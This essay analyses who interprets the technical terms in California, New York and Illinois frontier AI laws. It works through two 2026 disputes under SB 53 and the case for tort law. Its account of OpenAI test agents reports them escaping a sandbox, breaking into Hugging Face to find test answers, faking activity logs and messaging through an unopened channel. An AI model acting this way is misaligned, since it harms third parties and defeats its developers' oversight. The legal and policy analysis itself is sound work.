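# Who should interpret technical AI safety terms when no expert agency exists

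## The terms in frontier AI laws and who applies them now

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which are very large general-purpose AI systems of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Current state laws define these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. A company that builds them must, among other things, publish a safety plan, follow it, and report certain dangerous events to the state. Someone has to decide whether a particular model poses a "catastrophic risk", or whether a particular mishap is a "critical safety incident", under these laws. In older fields such as aviation or medicines, a specialist agency answers most questions about what a statute's technical terms require. California has no such agency for AI, so these decisions fall to the companies themselves, an emergency-services office, the attorney general (the state's chief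 legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them for the state) and, in the end, judges. New York has given rule-making power to a new office inside its financial regulator.

Lawyers use "interpretation" for three jobs that require different skills. The first is saying what a term means in general, for instance whether "loss of control" includes a model that ignores an order to stop while running in a sealed test environment. The second is applying the term to facts. An engineer and a judge may agree on what "loss of control" means and still disagree about what a model did on a given night and whether that was enough. The third is filling in the details of a legal duty, which is closer to writing law than to reading it. A legislature can let an agency do this by rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a draft, takes public comment and then issues rules that bind as a statute does.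 Courts do the first two jobs, but only when somebody brings a case, and they do not issue codes in advance. An office that receives incident reports may apply a definition many times without the power to settle its meaning for anyone else.

How much interpretation a law needs depends on how it is drafted. In legal theory, a rule fixes its content in advance, as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour does. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the content to whoever applies it. Rules take more effort to write but are easier to apply, and a company can know whether it complies before it acts. They also cover some harmless cases, miss some dangerous ones, and go out of date. Standards stay current longer, but nobody knows exactly what one requires until someone with authority has applied it, so the choice of interpreter matters much more than it does under a rule. The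 American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a fair argument against detailed technical rules, but it leaves open who should interpret the standards that replace them.

### The definitions

California's SB 1047, the earliest of the texts, never became law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its central term was "critical harm", which in the version that reached the governor meant, roughly, mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; and other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill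 set no number for "mass casualties". Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. Reasonable care is the standard used in negligence law, and it means the precautions a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Judges and juries have long applied it to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, but they have no experience of applying it to the training of a frontier model.

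SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a different central term, catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following: giving "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already public in "substantially similar form", from lawful federal activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.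 A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

The table sorts the main terms by what the drafters fixed with a number and what they left to judgement.

| Term | Numbers | Words that call for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Critical harm (SB 1047, vetoed 2024) | $500 million | "mass casualties", "materially enabled", "comparable severity" |
| Critical harm (RAISE Act as signed in December 2025) | 100 people; $1 billion | "materially enabled", "no meaningful human intervention" |
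| Catastrophic risk (SB 53; RAISE Act as amended in March 2026) | more than 50 people; more than $1 billion | "foreseeable", "material", "materially contribute", "expert-level", "meaningful" |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53; RAISE Act as amended) | none of its own | "loss of control", "deceptive techniques", "materially increased" |
| Frontier model (SB 53; RAISE Act as amended) | more than 10^26 computing operations in training | "broad data set", "material modifications" |
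| Large frontier developer (SB 53; RAISE Act as amended) | more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | none |

A company can check the 10^26 operations in this table against its training logs and the $500 million against its accounts. The 50 people and the $1 billion have to be forecast, because they measure harm from an event that has not happened. To decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, a developer has to estimate how bad an incident would be and how likely it is, and the only guidance on likelihood is the words "foreseeable" and "material". If a model added a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that kills several hundred people, one careful reader might call that risk material and another might not, and neither would have misread the statute. The list of crimes is also hard to apply, because murder and theft depend in law on the offender's state of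 mind, and the definition doesn't specify what would stand in for intent in a model.

A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report to the state, takes one of four forms in SB 53:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), alters them or carries them off, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
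- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury follows;
- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring.

Only the deception form requires no actual harm, so it is the one most likely to come up in a lab's routine work. It is also the hardest to apply. A reader has to decide whether the model deceived its developer, whether it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, and whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", when the definition of catastrophic risk itself uses the word "material". Two disputes in 2026, one involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face and one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, were about how far California's law reaches.

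Even within SB 53, "critical safety incident" has more than one meaning. In the chapter that protects whistleblowers, the term also covers foundation models below the computing threshold, and it includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage. The chapter protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, so the wider meaning determines which employees it covers.

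Companies themselves supply much of the remaining meaning. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds the developer uses to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it decides when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and asks developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Since a developer violates the law by failing to comply with its own framework, some disputes under SB 53 will be about the meaning of a document that the defendant wrote. A vague framework is harder to enforce than a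 precise one, so the law gives developers a reason to write vaguely even though its purpose is transparency.

SB 53 does not impose a duty of "reasonable care." The legislature mentioned "due care" only in its findings, as something on which collective safety will partly depend. But SB 53 leaves obligations under other law unchanged, so a person injured by a frontier model can still sue for negligence, and a court would then have to decide what reasonable care required of the developer.

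New York adopted nearly the same wording, but only after amending its first version. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025 used the term "critical harm" and forbade a large developer to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of it. Hochul signed on condition that the legislature amend the act. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval memorandum, in which she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025) had already reported that her redraft replaced the original with text very close to SB 53. *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (MLex, 2026) reports that she signed the resulting amendment in March 2026. The new version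 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeals and replaces the earlier article. It replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", using California's definition, and drops the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk. It is doubtful that this fixed the lack of specificity. The new article is more specific about paperwork, listing ten framework topics and the contents of each report. But the terms that determine which risks are serious enough to matter, "foreseeable" and "material", are no more exact than in California's law. A few changes in wording suggest closer supervision. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A developer in California may also set its own reasonable schedule for submitting summaries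 of risks from internal use, while in New York the new office must agree to the schedule.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, most of which takes effect in January 2027. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that all three share scope, definitions and core obligations. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from January 2028, which brings in more standards. Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That phrase has a settled meaning for company accounts but not yet for frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's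 July analysis of *SB 53* (2025) cited complaints that the field was immature and lacked evaluation standards. The auditor must also assess a developer's "internal controls", which DLA Piper (2026) notes the act does not otherwise define.

The older vocabulary still appears in state bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from that February, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

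### Who holds which power

Suppose that engineers at a large developer covered by California's law find that a model has been hiding some of its actions from the software that monitors it. The developer decides whether this is a critical safety incident. If it decides that it is, it has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response body, and must explain why the incident qualifies. The company therefore writes the first interpretation of the statute in the case. The office must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. If the developer decides that the event does not qualify, it files nothing, and the state will learn of the event only if an employee or a member of the public comes forward. The attorney general can then sue for a penalty, arguing that the company should have reported,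 and a judge has to decide what the statute's terms mean.

The New York and Illinois laws follow the same outline. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois adopted New York's 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15 days, and that reports go to both the attorney general and the emergency agency. In both states the deadline can start running when a developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot safely delay its own decision on how to classify the event.

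| Task | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (2026 act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes safety plans and reports | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a summary of each yearly audit |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Makes rules | Office of Emergency Services, only to recognize equivalent federal reporting requirements | The new office, to implement the act "as needed" | Emergency management agency lists equivalent federal requirements after consulting the attorney general |
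| Advises on changes to the law | Department of Technology, on three definitions of scope | The new office, on the whole act | A report that aggregates the incidents reviewed also recommends updates to the act |
| Audits developers | Nobody under the act | Nobody under the act | Independent auditor, from 2028 |
| Sues for penalties | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
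| Decides disputes | Courts | Courts | Courts |

The laws in the table differ most on rulemaking. California's Office of Emergency Services may issue regulations only to name federal laws or guidance documents whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that meets a named federal requirement also meets California's reporting duty. Federal drafters could therefore influence what the state's terms mean, but the office cannot use this power to define "material". Illinois has a broader version of this provision. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it also covers risk mitigation and audits.

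New York's office, by contrast, may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article", and may consider further reporting and publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. This grant is broad, but it does not name "catastrophic risk" or any other definition for the office to elaborate. That omission could affect how much weight a court gives the office's reading if a developer challenges a rule. The office can also impose some penalties without going to court, but only over the registration statements and fees that large developers owe it. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The office depends on the attorney general to sue over a missed incident report or a developer's breach of its framework.

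Private citizens can do little to enforce these laws. New York's act creates no private right of action, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports the same of Illinois. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, but an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger may sue under SB 53's whistleblower chapter. A court hearing that case may have to decide whether the employee had "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The first court to interpret "catastrophic risk" may well do so in an employment dispute, while deciding a question about an employee's beliefs rather than directly about the model.

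A smaller gap concerns developers that pass the computing threshold but have less than $500 million in revenue. California and New York both require them to report incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. It is therefore hard to see who would bring a penalty case against a smaller firm that would let a court interpret the terms. In any case that does reach a Californian court, the judge has one general instruction, that SB 53 "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". This favours a broad reading of the reporting duties but does not make "material" any easier to measure.

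### How California came to have no rule-maker

California's legislature twice considered a body with power to keep the law's terms up to date, but did not end up with one either time. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to receive developers' certifications and issue guidance. It would also have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. Anthropic and other critics pressed for changes, and in August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The new wording was a real concession, because developers who cannot predict a model's behaviour cannot honestly give much assurance about what it will not do. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, which a court can examine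 after the event by asking what other careful developers do.

The bill still included a Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the committee analyses, the board would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, adopted regulations to update which models the bill covered, and set auditing standards. This would have been at least the start of an expert interpreter, but Newsom vetoed the bill. In the passages the analyses quote, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models while smaller ones might prove as dangerous, that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not criticize the board in those passages.

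Newsom then convened a working group under Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, whose report of June 2025 shaped SB 53. The report advised legislators to provide ways to update numerical thresholds and to replace the metric altogether. The July 2025 version of SB 53 did this by allowing the attorney general to redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The committee's July analysis gives two reasons for the power. As training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing power than the statute specifies, and computing power may stop being the best proxy for danger. The attorney general would have had to consult academics, industry and the open-source community, and to prefer definitions that a developer could apply to itself before training began and that outsiders could verify. The attorney general would have needed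 new legislation to bring in smaller developers or those well behind the frontier.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still warned against letting bodies outside the legislature redefine the law's scope, "particularly ones without subject matter expertise", and suggested that yearly review by a legislative committee might do more to keep the definition current. They also called the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability vague and contradictory. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued that "catastrophic risk" lacked objective thresholds and left room for subjective readings by whistleblowers and regulators. The complaints about vagueness and outside redefinition are in some tension, because the usual remedy for a vague term is to let somebody clarify it by rule. They are consistent only if the legislature clarifies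 the terms itself, in the statute. The point about expertise is harder to answer, since the July bill gave the attorney general no technical staff.

By September the bill no longer included this power. The committee's September analysis lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no further reason. Instead, the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own computer projects, must report to the legislature every year on whether to update three definitions. The same amendments removed the independent audits due from 2030. Auditors would have had to identify any part of a developer's safety plan that was too unclear to tell whether the developer had complied with it. The July bill sent incident reports to the attorney general, but the September version sent them to the Office of Emergency Services. The July analysis had already raised the question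 of whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat.

The legislature tightened the definitions, partly in response to complaints that they were vague. In July a "dangerous capability" had included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and any unauthorized access to a model's weights had been a reportable incident. By September an attack counted only if it proceeded without meaningful human oversight, and access to weights counted only if it resulted in death or injury. The committee broadened the law in one respect, by cutting the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. Much of the narrowing came from added qualifiers. In July a developer had to report that a model had deceived it to escape monitoring; in the enacted law it has to report this only if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Such qualifiers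 reduce the number of reportable events but make each event harder to classify. In September the Chamber of Commerce coalition, still opposed unless the bill changed further, complained of the "inherently subjective nature" of the terms in the whistleblower provisions.

The attorney general's lost power would not have solved the problem, because it covered only which companies the law applies to, and SB 53 already defines that mostly with numbers. Neither version gave anyone authority to say by rule what makes a risk or a contribution to harm "material". The Department of Technology's advisory role has the same limit. Its first report, due by January 1, 2027, must consider the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

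## Two disputes in 2026 over what California's law covers

In the first eight months after SB 53 came into force, two events involving OpenAI raised the question of what the law covers. In February a watchdog group accused the company of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety plan required. That dispute is about the meaning of wording that OpenAI wrote. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Whether the law covers that incident depends on definitions in the statute. Company staff, state officials, journalists and outside lawyers have done most of the interpreting so far.

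### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that the test prompted models to attempt advanced attacks on software inside an isolated environment, without the filters that normally block such activity. Without being told to, the agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task) got out of the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and injured no one. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

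SB 53 can still cover the incident even though the main model was unreleased. The definition of a frontier model does not depend on release, and the state's incident form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Nobody has reported an injury from stolen or altered model weights. "Loss of control" fairly describes what happened, but it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

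The limb covering harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materializes comes closer to applying. The statutory definition of that risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and both occurred. A lawyer might add that this limb sets no minimum size for the "harm". However, the risk that materializes must be one of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and it is hard to argue that such a risk materialized when the actual damage was so much smaller. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) rule out all three limbs for lack of harm.

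### Deceiving the developer

The remaining limb covers deception and, in the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets three conditions that must all hold. The model must use deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. The deception must also fall "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it must be deception that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

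Breaking through a network barrier subverts a control, but it isn't obviously deception, because it need not mislead anyone. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the deception element was arguable. The agents had tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers, but they might just have been using every means available, and public reports did not then show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

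The evidence of deception grew stronger in August, when METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is a very clear example of a deceptive technique that could defeat monitoring, but the statute also requires the deception to serve a particular purpose, and the agents' purpose is uncertain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many agents were preoccupied with satisfying the test's automatic marking. That part of the statute describes their conduct well if they falsified records so that OpenAI's staff would not notice what they were doing, but if they only wanted a better mark, they were cheating on a test. The obvious evidence of their purpose would be the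 models' written reasoning, which OpenAI holds. In one extract OpenAI published, an agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which suggests that it recognized a limit but not that it concealed anything.

Anthropic's case shows how much depends on this element. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organizations' systems. Its witness told California legislators in August that Claude had not broken out of anything, because an outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake. The organizations suffered much the same kind of intrusion as Hugging Face did, but it would be hard to argue that Claude deceived Anthropic. The element depends on how a model treats its developer, which matters little to a third party whose servers the model has entered.

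### Was the test designed to elicit this behaviour?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July, reads the statute as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. There is a case for this, since OpenAI asked its models to find and exploit weaknesses, and they did so, though against the wrong targets. The word "context" is also loose enough that it could cover whatever happens during a test. The exception has a sensible purpose too, because developers would have a reason to test less if they had to file a report every time a test brought out the dangerous behaviour it was designed to find.

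On the other reading, the exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena point out that this test aimed to measure hacking ability on a set task in a controlled setting, and that to their knowledge nobody designed it with an attack on a real company in mind. The grammar supports them, because "this behavior" refers back to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, and a hacking test is not designed to elicit that. An example of a test that is designed to elicit it is one in which researchers give a model both a motive and an opportunity to disable its monitor. If any evaluation were enough, the legislature could have stopped at "outside of an evaluation", since the rest of the phrase would add nothing. It is also awkward to argue that OpenAI designed a test to elicit an escape when it had built the environment to prevent one.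 The narrower exception is the better reading of the text, and SB 53's instruction that courts construe it liberally also supports that reading.

It would still leave developers with considerable influence, because the evidence of what a test was "designed to elicit" is mostly in their own planning documents. A company that listed attempted escape as a behaviour to watch for in every hacking test could bring many more incidents within the exception. It is unclear whether a court would accept such a list at face value.

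Neither reading of the exception covers training runs, where some of the relevant conduct took place. OpenAI reports that agents first found ways to reach the internet, and to exchange messages through a channel the company had not opened to them, during training runs in May and June. A complaint about those months would have to show deception and increased risk. The definition of a frontier model might also be an obstacle, because it requires that the model "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model partway through training may not have reached that number.

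### What would count as materially increased risk

SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. It could be the developer's last risk assessment, the level of risk the day before the incident, or the risk from comparable models. The word "demonstrates" suggests that the deception must be evidence of greater risk but need not have caused it. On that reading, one can reasonably argue that the Hugging Face incident qualifies. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that theoretical hacking capabilities "do apply in real-world settings", and in August called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

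Arnold and Llerena nevertheless consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability increases the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models, and an intrusion with limited financial loss is far less serious than mass injury. OpenAI's witness at the August hearing also stressed that the conditions behind the incident were not representative of normal deployment. The definition of catastrophic risk weakens this point because it covers a model's development and use as well as its deployment.

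Numerical estimates would not settle whether a risk had materially increased. Suppose a developer put the yearly chance of its models contributing to a billion-dollar cyberattack at 1 in 10,000, then raised the estimate to 1 in 1,000 after an incident. The expected loss from an attack of that size would rise from $100,000 a year to $1 million. A lawyer could argue that the increase is material because the risk grew tenfold, or that it is immaterial because the probability rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Either approach gives an odd result if the baseline is the developer's own last assessment. A company that had already assumed the worst about its models would learn little from an incident and have less to report than a company that was taken by surprise.

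The developer also has to decide quickly, since it has 15 days to report after "discovering" the incident. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face, so a report would have been due by about August 4. The company published its full technical account on August 26, after that deadline, but the law allows a developer to amend a report later, which makes filing early less risky. Members of an internal team had seen unauthorized messages and internet access earlier, in late May. If that was discovery of a reportable incident, the deadline passed in June. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole arrangement because, they argue, it is often impossible to tell whether an event involved deception or signals greater risk without the information that a report is meant to produce.

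### What the Office of Emergency Services decided

On August 10, two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of the Office of Emergency Services, was asked whether the state's SB 53 portal had received any reports. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for the law's requirements.

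Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, responded by listing the thresholds as she understood them: computing power, spending, death or injury to 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Neither she nor Snow mentioned deception in that exchange. The background paper that legislators were using for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left out deception, the only criterion that could plausibly have applied. It described reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages. The office may have considered deception in private, but Snow gave no reasoning on it, and he spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings.

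A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true of the law in general, but it doesn't help decide this case. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, declined to classify the incident while the company's investigation continued, and offered to follow up with the committee.

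Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said the law left "gaping holes" because a very serious cyberattack might cause less than $1 billion in damage. She expected the state to learn more from the companies' voluntary disclosures than from what SB 53 required them to file.

The office's conclusion has very little legal force. The code section setting out its powers, reproduced by Counsel Stack, doesn't authorize it to define a critical safety incident or make binding decisions about whether one has occurred. Snow was not even reviewing a company's report, since by his own account the companies had disclosed the events voluntarily. His answer does not bind the courts or the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation. The incident is also the subject of a lawsuit. If the state sued OpenAI for failing to report,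 the company could cite Snow's answer as a sign that its reading of the law was reasonable. This would probably not be a complete defence, because SB 53 excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith but has no similar exception for a missing report.

In practice the answer could matter much more. The next developer whose agents break into another company during a test can cite an official's statement that a similar event was not reportable. Snow also told legislators that his office had begun briefing frontier developers on their duties and was writing procedures for handling reports. Such advice may influence what companies report more than any court does, and the public will see little of it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that early choices about how to triage incident information will shape California's risk management for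 years. The office is at least acquiring some expertise, since Michael Chen, one of the report's co-authors, now works there.

### Proposals to change the wording

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had "multiple state pathways" to trigger it. He may be right, but the damage was far below the $500 million in that bill's definition of critical harm, so its other duties would have had to cover the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points to mandatory audits and an obligation to take further measures against loss of control. These might have made the intrusion less likely, but that is different from requiring a company to report it.

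OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked for its own amendment on August 21. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define such an incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data. This definition would be much easier to apply to the Hugging Face case than the present text, since nobody would have to establish deception, the design of a test or a change in catastrophic risk. It would not cover an escape that stayed inside the developer's own network, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections there.

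OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a chief executive, Darren Kimura, who suspects that smaller competitors would find the monitoring harder to afford. A company that helps to draft a definition can influence its meaning well before any dispute arises, and its rivals will have to follow that definition too. Arnold and Llerena would go further than new wording and give an agency narrow power to refine the reporting duty by rule. They argue that the events worth reporting will change as the technology does.

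### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

The February dispute was over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company sorts its models by how dangerous their capabilities are and commits to safeguards for each level. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping further safeguards that this rating required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from misbehaving on its own, for example by acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

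OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI explained that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over extended periods. The Midas Project had read the framework as requiring them whenever a model is rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and presented the safety report as a clarification. Calvin wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

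Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, someone has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. The company acknowledges that it has no definitive test and relies on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report in question, gives the critics some support. The model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, "showing proficiency in autonomous operations". These tests do not settle whether it has long-range autonomy, because the longest operations took place in an emulated network without active defenders.

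The company treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it applied the rating because it could not rule this out. It was also uncertain about autonomy, but there it took the model's failure to demonstrate the capability as sufficient reason to leave the extra safeguards off. There may be good technical reasons for the difference, but when the tests are inconclusive, whoever chooses the burden of proof largely decides whether the safeguards apply.

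A court would have to separate two duties in SB 53. The first is not to make materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI here. The second is to comply with the framework. This duty has no such exception, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its own interpretation would not help it if a judge concluded that, on the day of release, the framework meant what the Midas Project thought it meant. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. It is an open question whether they would do the same with a safety plan that a statute required the company to write, and the answer would greatly affect how companies draft these plans.

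Calling the safety report a clarification raises another problem. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, but the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI had nothing to modify if its framework had always contained the second condition, but if the condition was new, the company should have published an amended framework. A passage in a report on a single model probably would not be enough. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release in any case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which may choose their own safety plan and change it as needed.

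A law of this kind makes the company the first interpreter almost by design. OpenAI chose the framework's words, ran the tests that determined whether they applied, and explained what they meant before any official had to look. Ziosi defends the general approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. That division of labour is reasonable, and OpenAI's staff surely know more than a court does about what GPT-5.3-Codex can do. But California has given no agency the job of saying what a framework requires. Here, a private group did the checking from published documents, without access to the test results, and it cannot sue under SB 53.

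SB 53's civil penalties cover a developer's failure to follow its own framework, as WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) confirms. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on the complaint, or even confirm or deny an investigation. No lawsuit, settlement or ruling on the complaint is publicly known.

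## The case for judges and juries

Anyone injured by a frontier model can already sue its developer for negligence. Negligence is part of tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let people recover money from those who wrongfully harm them. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty exists even if no legislature predicted the events that caused the harm. They give the example of a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages machines around the world. Two years after the paper came out, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, though they did far less damage than the worm in the example.

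The main attraction of leaving interpretation to courts is the breadth of negligence law. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) defends negligence as the common law's "most general and flexible cause of action". He thinks it suits the "polymathic and protean character of foundation models", meaning that one model can do many kinds of work and serve as a chatbot, a tool or an agent. Nobody could list in advance the precautions such a system needs. SB 53 is an attempt to list the events that matter, so lawyers had to ask whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company. A jury in a negligence case could skip that question and ask whether OpenAI had been careful enough.

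Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence to strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. He argues that negligence takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. A filter that refuses questions about viruses may stop an attacker but also a vaccine researcher, and a court can consider both effects when deciding whether leaving the filter off was reasonable.

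Judges are also harder to lobby than an agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort cases go to many courts in many states, so a company has no single office to lobby. They concede that companies can still lobby legislatures to limit liability. SB 53 gives the argument some force. The bill lost its audits and the attorney general's rulemaking power after industry groups objected, whereas a company cannot privately propose softer wording to a judge.

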